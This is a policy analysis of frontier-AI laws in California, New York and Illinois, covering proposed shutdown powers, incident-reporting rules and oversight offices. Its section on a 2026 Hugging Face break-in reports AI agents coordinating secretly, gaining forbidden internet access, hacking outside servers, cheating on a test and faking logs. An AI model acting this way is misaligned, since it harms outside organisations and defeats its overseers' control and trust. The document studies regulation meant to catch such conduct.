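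A bar on unreasonable risk is attractive because it addresses the decision the public cares about most, which is whether to release a model. SB 53 lets a developer publish an accurate account of an alarming risk and then release the model anyway, whereas New York's original text would have prohibited the release if the risk was unreasonable. But somebody has to decide whether a risk is unreasonable, and the measurement problem makes that very difficult. Suppose a developer's experts put the chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people at 1 in 10,000. That is an expected loss of 10 lives, or $100 million at $10 million a life. If the model would bring its users $2 billion in benefits, a court that simply compared costs and benefits would allow the release. If an outside expert put the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the same court would forbid it.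 Some people would also object to the method itself, since it lets a company risk mass deaths if its product is useful enough.

Colorado's legislators also dropped a duty of care, though from a law about discrimination rather than catastrophe. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, blamed industry lobbying and reported that the changes removed impact assessments as well.

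### What California's panel proposed

By late 2026 California's government was considering stronger measures than the ones Newsom had vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to work on new safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November he released the result, a report that the Government Operations Agency wrote with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature enacts them.

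The panel wants the state to set baseline safety and security standards for large frontier developers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed outside evaluators would check companies against the standards throughout training, development and release. Companies could no longer set themselves easy targets, and judges would have a starting point for deciding what "reasonable" means. Choi notes that breaking an official standard can count as proof of carelessness in a negligence case, so good state standards might also strengthen victims' claims.

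The burden of proof would also shift to companies. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which strongly supports the plan, Wiblin explains that companies would have to prove they comply, and that a court could make this proof a condition of any further development. This resembles Britain's "reasonably practicable" duty, under which the employer has to justify itself. But the company would be proving that it met the standards, and a model could meet them all and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

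One objection is that officials may write bad standards. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 commentary, accepted that the lack of safety standards is a deficiency but opposed imposing them then, because its author doubted that policymakers could design them well. The panel's partial answer is to draw on national and international standards. Wiblin also praises drafts from a group called Guidelight AI Standards, which the report cites. Neither would solve the problem of testing models that can tell when they are being tested.

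**Emergency shutdown.** Every company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models and would have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting or copying itself elsewhere. If a company did not act on an imminent danger, officials could order the shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

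Those limits matter because a shutdown can itself cause harm. If a hospital relied on the model, blocking one dangerous ability would be much better than shutting the whole model down. The power would also do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published, since anyone with a copy could keep running it.

The panel is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. If a company used 30% and the state set a cap of 20%, the company would have to return a third of that work to people or drop it.

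It is hard to define what the cap covers. If an engineer goes home after telling an AI agent to run 500 training experiments and pick the best one, the company could call this human research done with a very good tool. Wiblin, who considers the cap the most important part of the plan, says the law will need a definition that companies cannot evade by relabelling the work. He also noticed that governor-elect Xavier Becerra did not mention the cap when welcoming the report.

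The panel's proposals would fill one gap in SB 53's coverage by counting a company that spends heavily on AI research as a large developer, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, welcomed this idea in a statement collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). But the proposals cover only catastrophic risk. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, noted that they leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children, though the panel's members think a system for testing models would later make those harms easier to assess.

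When a law takes effect may matter as much as what it requires. Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in the summer of 2027, months before an ordinary bill passed that year would take effect. For a law to take effect sooner, the Legislature could pass an urgency measure, which takes effect on signature but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Or the governor could call a special session, where a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

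### What Amodei proposed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants similar powers at the federal level. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added that officials should have the power to stop, or at least discourage, the release of models with a significant risk of causing a catastrophe. On 30 November Amodei extended the idea to training. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, sets out his five rules:

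- Developers must assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators must work inside the companies with the kind of access that employees have.
- A company must wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government can block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match.

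The waiting period would matter most if AI made development much faster. Suppose a company could train a new model every 30 days, with each one helping to build the next, and so produce about 12 generations a year. A 60-day wait before each model could help would reduce that to about four, and a 90-day wait to about three. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily, which would still allow about eight. The real slowdown would be smaller because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

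The power to block training is also broader than the emergency powers in other proposals. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Proposal | What officials could do | When they could do it |
|---|---|---|
| California's panel | Order a model to shut down | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control |
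| FRONTIER Act | Suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Its actions present an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei | Block training or deployment | Abilities have passed set limits without matching safeguards |

Amodei's rule would let officials act before a disaster was close, which is sensible if the danger is a model that could escape or sabotage its own tests. But officials would have to measure abilities and safeguards well enough to say that the safeguards were no longer enough for the model's abilities. Anthropic could not always do this for its own models, and gave that as a reason for weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy.

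### Capture, queues and censorship

The best-known critic of such plans is David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and later chaired his council of science advisers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic account, also quotes his remark in August that testing before release would be a "DMV for AI", in which models would wait for approval while China caught up.

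The charge of regulatory capture has some basis, since compliance costs burden small companies most. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would cover only the biggest developers, which leaves out most start-ups. President Trump's own complaint that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders also fits badly with the charge.

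A more careful version of the objection is that there may be too few evaluators. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. It gives the FRONTIER Act some credit for requiring ongoing outside assessment only of very large developers. The problem would return if a growing company entered that tier and could not find an evaluator. A legislature could set a deadline after which a delayed review no longer holds up a release, but a dangerous model might then be released before an overworked evaluator finished reviewing it.

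In September, Sacks asked why Amodei needed a law at all. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the industry, so they can slow down without permission if their models frighten them. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei replied, according to InfoCom, that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. Anthropic's record supports him, since the company gave up its commitment to pause partly because it could not meet the strictest requirements alone.

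Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting official approval to replace product liability. The November proposal would rule this out by keeping developers liable for harm even if they had followed every safety rule. It would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one.

His objection about censorship is harder to dismiss. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his prediction that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until their developers dealt with "disinformation" and dissent. A power to block any model that officials consider unsafe could be misused this way. Drafters can reduce the danger by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model, such as weapons and loss of control, and by letting developers appeal quickly to a court.

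Other critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. Representative Ro Khanna had already objected in September that Amodei's earlier plan lacked criminal penalties and a pause on self-improving AI, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported.

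Even if all these proposals were rejected, the government could still intervene in release decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models. Anthropic said it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cite legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. They would prefer a new expert agency with its own rules for safety testing.

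## Requiring reports of incidents and of internal risks

Officials cannot use a power to block or shut down a model until they know something has gone wrong, and the developer usually knows first. All three state laws therefore require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The first serious test of these duties came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

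### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word:

1. Stolen weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophe: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
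3. Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers must report stolen weights, catastrophe and loss of control to California only after harm has occurred, so only the deception category can cover a warning sign. For example, if spies copy the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer cannot get the copy back, and the thieves can remove the model's safeguards. Yet the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to an injury, and by then it may be unable to tell that its model was involved.

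The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last weeks, explains that amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. SB 1047 had also covered the theft or escape of model weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

Under SB 53, property damage alone rarely makes an incident reportable. A loss of control that breaks one person's wrist is reportable, but a model that escaped and destroyed $900 million of data without injuring anyone would fit neither that category nor the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The whistleblower chapter defines incidents separately and includes a theft of weights that leads to property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but doesn't affect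 what the company must report. SB 53 contains no explanation for the difference, which may be an accident of late redrafting.

The same problem weakens the rule for emergencies. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose a developer learns that a gang has stolen its weights and plans to use them tomorrow to attack a waterworks. The theft has injured nobody, so it is not yet a critical safety incident and the deadline does not apply. A drafter can avoid this by applying the emergency rule to any event that poses such a risk, even if it is not a critical safety incident.

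### When the clock starts

| | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
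| EU Code of Practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a slow investigation can delay it. SB 53 does not settle whether a developer has "discovered" an incident when its engineers know the facts but its lawyers have not decided how to classify them. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by starting the reporting period when the developer learns the facts.

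The New York State Senate text gives two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or", but does not specify which applies if they fall on different days. A developer that learned the facts on 1 March and finished its legal analysis on 22 March might claim that its deadline was 25 March, not 4 March. A court would probably reject that claim, since it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, but adding "whichever is earlier" would have prevented the argument.

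The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, perhaps because a cyberattack may still be spreading.

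California may soon have the shortest general deadline. According to CalMatters, the panel that reported to Newsom in November proposed cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents that developers must report.

Reports written to a short deadline lack detail. OpenAI published what it called preliminary findings the day after linking its agents to Hugging Face, and needed another five weeks to publish a full technical account. A law can require both an early report and a fuller one later, as the Code does. After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws require little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report, but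 it can also leave the state with a first report that it knows is incomplete.

In all three states, developers can also comply by meeting a federal reporting standard, if state officials have designated one at least as strict as their own. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California does not, so its officials could depend on the federal government to tell them about an incident at a company in the state.

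### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account. During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service and found a way onto the internet that OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, the company opened a security incident, blocked some of the routes they had used, and later resumed testing.

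By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board. They were taking a test of hacking skill that included tasks no OpenAI model had solved, and some looked for the answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July these agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, executed code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running on an internal research model did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

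Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible (Gold, 2026, *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers*). It made the attack public on 16 July. According to KQED, the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

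| Category in SB 53 | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights | No, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of dangerous conduct, but the damage came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again without injury |
| Deception | Arguably |

The models did try to deceive OpenAI. Its technical report found that they sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to hide that they had cheated. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could reply that the models were trying to fool a test's grader, which is not obviously part of its "controls or monitoring".

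The exception for tests probably does not exempt OpenAI from reporting, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's test measured whether models could exploit flaws in software. If the exception covered everything that happened during a test, a developer could lose control of its most dangerous models while their safeguards were reduced and never have to report it.

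It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It was running without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, and it was trying to cheat on a test.

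This matters only if the model was a frontier model. OpenAI said the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but has not published how much computing power it used to train either. If McCandlish was right that the incident was unregulated because of the 10^26 threshold, SB 53 encouraged a report but did not require one.

The law did not require a report under the three categories that depend on harm, but it may have required one for deception if the model was large enough, so a cautious lawyer would have filed one. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The evidence of tampered logs became public 16 days later, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so his answer may not have taken it into account.

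No report to the state is publicly known. Because incident reports are confidential, this is weak evidence that none was made, but Snow's answer suggests that his office had not treated the event as reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee holding the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days after OpenAI did. Mission Local reports that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, none of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting duty. Because none caused injuries or enormous losses, each could qualify only if the model had deceived its developer, and there is less public evidence about whether these models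 did. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

### What an earlier report could have done

If the law had required a report whenever a model got around its developer's limits, the deadline would have depended on which of OpenAI's discoveries started the reporting period.

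| What OpenAI knew | Report due under a 15-day rule | Under a 72-hour rule | Under a 48-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 10 June | 29 May | 28 May |
| 27 June: an alert leads staff to the message board | 12 July | 30 June | 29 June |
| 5 July: the company opens a security incident | 20 July | 8 July | 7 July |
| 20 July: staff link the agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 22 July |

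If the reporting period had started on 27 June, the deadline for informing the state would have fallen 11 days before the break-in began under a 72-hour rule, and on the second day of the break-in under a 15-day rule. California's proposed move from 15 days to 48 hours would therefore have made a difference, but only with a wider definition. Under the current definition, even a one-hour deadline would probably not have led to a report.

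A report on 30 June might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's staff had the evidence and let the test continue, and officials would have had to see more in a short summary than the staff saw in the evidence. But if a report has to go outside the company, someone senior has to read it first. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, or did not understand what it meant, although a team had seen it in May.

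SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge starts the clock for reporting an incident. If the clock starts only when senior managers understand what happened, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than a well-run one. Courts often attribute what employees learn in their work to the company, but a drafter could settle the question by starting the clock when any employee responsible for safety or security learns the facts.

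### Summaries of risks from internal use

The summaries that large frontier developers send to California must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their frontier models internally. These summaries are the only routine reports to the state that cover unreleased models. The Hugging Face agents came mostly from such a model.

SB 53 requires a developer to summarise "any" assessment it has made, but does not directly order it to make one. A developer that has made no assessment therefore has nothing to summarise. If its safety framework promises an assessment every quarter, the developer has to carry it out and send the summary. But if the framework promises an assessment "when warranted", the developer could decide that none was warranted all year and send nothing.

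An official who receives no report cannot tell whether the developer found no risk, did not look, or ignored the law. Tax authorities deal with a similar problem by requiring a return even from people who owe no tax. A legislature could require an assessment at least every three months, with a signed statement listing the models assessed. It could also specify what a summary must contain, since a developer might otherwise summarize a 200-page study in two sentences.

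SB 53 also does not define "internal use," so it is unclear what the term covers. An engineer who has a new model write code is clearly using it. But a developer could argue that training or testing a model is not using it, and the Hugging Face agents were in a test. The first version of New York's RAISE Act made that distinction explicitly.

The summaries are due every three months by default, but all three states allow other schedules. In California, a developer may follow any "reasonable schedule" that it specifies and communicates in writing, so it could announce a yearly summary, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable. In New York, a developer may only request a different schedule, and the three-month interval applies until the state office agrees. Illinois's law also mentions its agency's agreement, but does so after a phrase about written updates, so a developer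 could claim that the agency has to agree only to the updates.

New York's rule is better for models that change quickly. If a company trains a new model every two months and sends its summaries once a year, it could release and replace five or six models before the state read about the first. Officials who can refuse a schedule can also ask for more frequent summaries when a company starts giving its models more freedom. However, the rule requires some negotiation, and overworked officials might agree to whatever the company asks.

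The Legislature first planned to make these assessments public, but according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a late change replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. There is a reasonable case for this, since an honest assessment might describe exactly how a model could evade its monitors. But it leaves a few officials as the only outsiders who regularly see what companies think about their most advanced models.

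### How widely to define an incident

Defenders of California's narrow definition do not want the state to receive too many trivial reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Newsom has since moved away from that position. In a September order, he asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as Kuang reported.

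Data protection law supports the worry about volume, because companies that fear a fine for not reporting report too much. Since May 2018, European companies have had 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at Britain's data regulator, said its breach phone line was getting about 500 calls a week, and roughly a third of them concerned breaches below the threshold for reporting.

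Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so the number of reports should be easier to manage. If five developers each sent ten reports a week, the state would get 2,600 a year, or ten a week for each of five analysts. But the count depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a badly written law could require 700 reports about it. Laws should let developers report related events together.

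A broad duty to report can also discourage developers from looking for problems. When the reporting deadline runs from the discovery of a problem, a company that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than one that barely monitors them, and may look more dangerous. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a separate duty to monitor, like the one in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

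Aviation has dealt with both problems for decades. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descending towards Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. If SB 53's approach to loss of control had applied to aviation, United would not have had to report the near miss, because nobody was injured.

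The United States has two reporting systems for aviation. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, of accidents and of listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone lands safely. Pilots and others can also report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

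The compulsory list is the easier part to copy. It names events that a crew can recognise without estimating how much danger they were in, whereas SB 53's deception category requires the developer to decide whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. A frontier law could list events in the same way:

- a model enters a computer system outside the company without its owner's permission;
- a model obtains internet access or administrator powers that the developer had denied it;
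- someone outside the company obtains a copy of an unreleased model's weights.

The first item would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, and the second would have covered what the team saw in late May. The second might produce most of the false alarms, because models in training often test the limits set on them. The state could accept monthly reports of minor cases and keep the 48- or 72-hour deadline for cases in which a model reaches the outside world.

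Voluntary confidential reporting may work less well for AI than for aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots make similar small mistakes, so their reports are easy to keep anonymous and the lessons are general. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and an account of an unusual escape could identify the company even without its name. A company facing lawsuits also has more reason to stay silent than a pilot protecting a career, so a legislature should not rely on voluntary reports for serious events.

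### What stays confidential

In all three states, incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records laws. California's Legislature said it exempted them because the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is plausible for the first few weeks after an incident. OpenAI's agents had exploited unknown flaws in software that other companies also use, and publishing the details before the software's maker fixed them would have helped criminals.

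Officials can share the reports with other parts of government. California lets the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" risks such as the loss of trade secrets. New York lets its office share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every incident report directly. Direct reporting speeds up enforcement, but may make companies write more defensively than they would to an investigator who cannot sue.

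The public gets only the agencies' anonymised yearly reports. So even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, nobody outside government would have learned of it from that report. The public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish. A company can also keep an incident quiet, as OpenAI did for weeks in the German case, according to Collins (2026) in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

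Secrecy also harms other companies that might be attacked. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued after the break-in that "secrecy is not the answer" and that defenders everywhere need better tools. His company is built on openly shared models, so he has a commercial interest in openness, but it had also just been broken into. If a rival laboratory had read about the message board in June, it could have checked whether its own agents were doing the same thing.

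A law on frontier AI could keep a report confidential for 90 days and then require a public version with dangerous details removed, much as security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The company could ask for an extension if it had not yet fixed a flaw.

Victims need to know much sooner. SB 53 requires developers to report some incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to warn a company that their model has attacked. Other laws may require a warning when personal data is involved. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had itself announced the intrusion. A smaller company might not have noticed an intrusion.

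## Binding government to monitor, report and take advice

Incident reports are useless if nobody reads them, so legislators can also impose duties of conduct on the officials who receive them. A statute can require an agency to review what developers send, publish what it learns, and answer its critics by a fixed date.

### What the state laws require of agencies

In a statute, "shall" normally creates a duty, while "may" gives officials a power they need not use. The texts from the California Legislature, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly assign government tasks in similar ways.

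| Task | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents | Shall | Shall | Shall |
| Review developers' incident reports | Shall | Shall | Shall |
| Review incident reports from the public | May | May | May |
| Send incident reports to other parts of government | May | May, and shall consider sending them to the Attorney General | May |
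| Produce an anonymised annual report on incidents | Shall, beginning 1 January 2027 | Shall, beginning 1 January 2028 | Shall, by 1 January 2029 |
| Recommend changes to the law | Shall, on three definitions | Shall, "if any" | Shall, "if any" |
| Accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's | May | May | Shall |
| Make rules to carry out the act | No general power | May | No general power |

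California divides these duties among three agencies. The Office of Emergency Services handles incidents, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, and the Attorney General must report separately each year on what whistleblowers have disclosed.

The acts require officials to review incident reports, but none sets a deadline for the review or requires the agency to investigate, reply to the developer or warn anyone. An official who reads a report and files it away has probably complied. The annual reports cover only incidents that officials have reviewed since the last annual report, so an agency with 40 unread incident reports could leave them all out. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the agency to state how many incident reports it received as well as how many it reviewed.

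A smaller flaw in California's law is that two of its reporting deadlines are ambiguous. The Department of Technology must report "on or before" 1 January 2027, but the other two agencies must report annually "beginning" on that day. The Office of Emergency Services could therefore argue that a first report in December 2027 would be on time. Illinois used the word "by", which avoids this ambiguity.

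With so few developers, an anonymised report also cannot describe an unusual incident in much detail. California's first report may have little to describe anyway, because the Office of Emergency Services decided that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. If a report listed no incidents, a legislator could not tell whether none had occurred or the definition was too narrow to include them. New York and Illinois allow for this by letting their agencies include anything else they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models.

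A duty written with "shall" can also be impossible to meet. Illinois's agency must designate at least one federal law or guidance document that meets four conditions, including independent audits equivalent to the state's own. If none does, the agency cannot comply with the act. Adding "if one exists" would have solved this.

### New York's oversight office

Of the three states, only New York has a new office dedicated to its frontier law. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Governor Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September,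 a little over three months before the act takes effect.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says existing department staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already at work, and more full-time staff would follow. The state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a team, according to the Ukrainian report *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* from Finance.ua, but the administration had not said how large the office would be.

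Large frontier developers must register through an online portal by 1 January 2027. Their disclosure statements give their addresses, three contacts for official inquiries and their main owners. A privately held company has to list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and will often have none to list. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

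The act forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no express power to refuse a complete statement because it thinks the developer's models are dangerous. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company that did not file for a year would owe $365,000, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that penalty equals about six and a half hours' revenue. The state can also take other enforcement action, but a spokesperson would not explain how that would work, The Paypers reports.

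The act funds the office by charging developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering it, but does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If five companies split an annual cost of $10.4 million equally, each would pay $2.08 million, while a split by revenue would produce very different amounts. Illinois also charges developers their share of the estimated cost, and adds any deficit from earlier years. SB 53 has no such fee, so California's agencies have to cover their costs from the state budget.

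Fees protect an office from a legislature that loses interest, but they make it depend on a handful of companies. If one of five companies paying equal fees stopped operating in New York, the other four would each pay 25% more, and they might question whether the office needed so many staff. Companies have less leverage when the department sets the amount, as it does in New York, than when they negotiate it.

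DIGIT's most useful power may be its power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models; Law Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists this power among the features of the final act. The office can consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks directly and to send it information after an incident, which could fix the problem of a first report that nobody has to complete. The department has already used guidance to settle when summaries of the risks from internal use are due. According to the National Law Review, the deadline is 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, so summaries for the first quarter of 2027 will be due by 30 April.

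The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, will help the office review companies' frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. If any donor has a stake in a developer, the centre will need a conflict-of-interest rule. Attorney General Letitia James has also created a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November.

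### Designing an advisory council

An agency that receives confidential reports and writes its own annual account of them is evaluating its own work. One remedy is a council of outside experts with a legal right to advise the agency and get an answer. None of the three state laws creates such a council for safety. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but its members are unpaid, it dissolves once it has reported, and the section has no effect until the legislature funds it.

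Britain's Climate Change Committee is a better model. Parliament created it in the Climate Change Act 2008, which also contains the duty to reach the 2050 emissions target. The committee has advised governments of both main parties. Schedule 1 of the Act covers most of what a drafter has to decide.

**Who appoints.** The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland jointly appoint the committee's chair and, after consulting the chair, between five and eight other members, so no single minister can fill it with allies. The governments must also consider whether the committee as a whole knows about nine subjects, from climate science to business competitiveness. An American state can divide appointments between the governor and the two houses of the legislature, but no single authority should pick most of the members. In the CalCompute consortium, the Secretary of Government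 Operations is one of three appointing authorities but picks eight of the 14 members.

Members of the UK's Climate Change Committee appointed in the latest round serve for five years and may get a second term, according to the UK Government's applicant pack, *Climate Change Committee, Member (x3)* (2025). The governments that appoint members can remove them for missing six months of meetings, for bankruptcy, or for being "unable or unfit" in the governments' opinion. The last ground is broad enough to worry a member who has embarrassed a minister. A drafter could require written reasons for any removal, or replace the two terms with one longer term so that members don't have to please the government to be reappointed.

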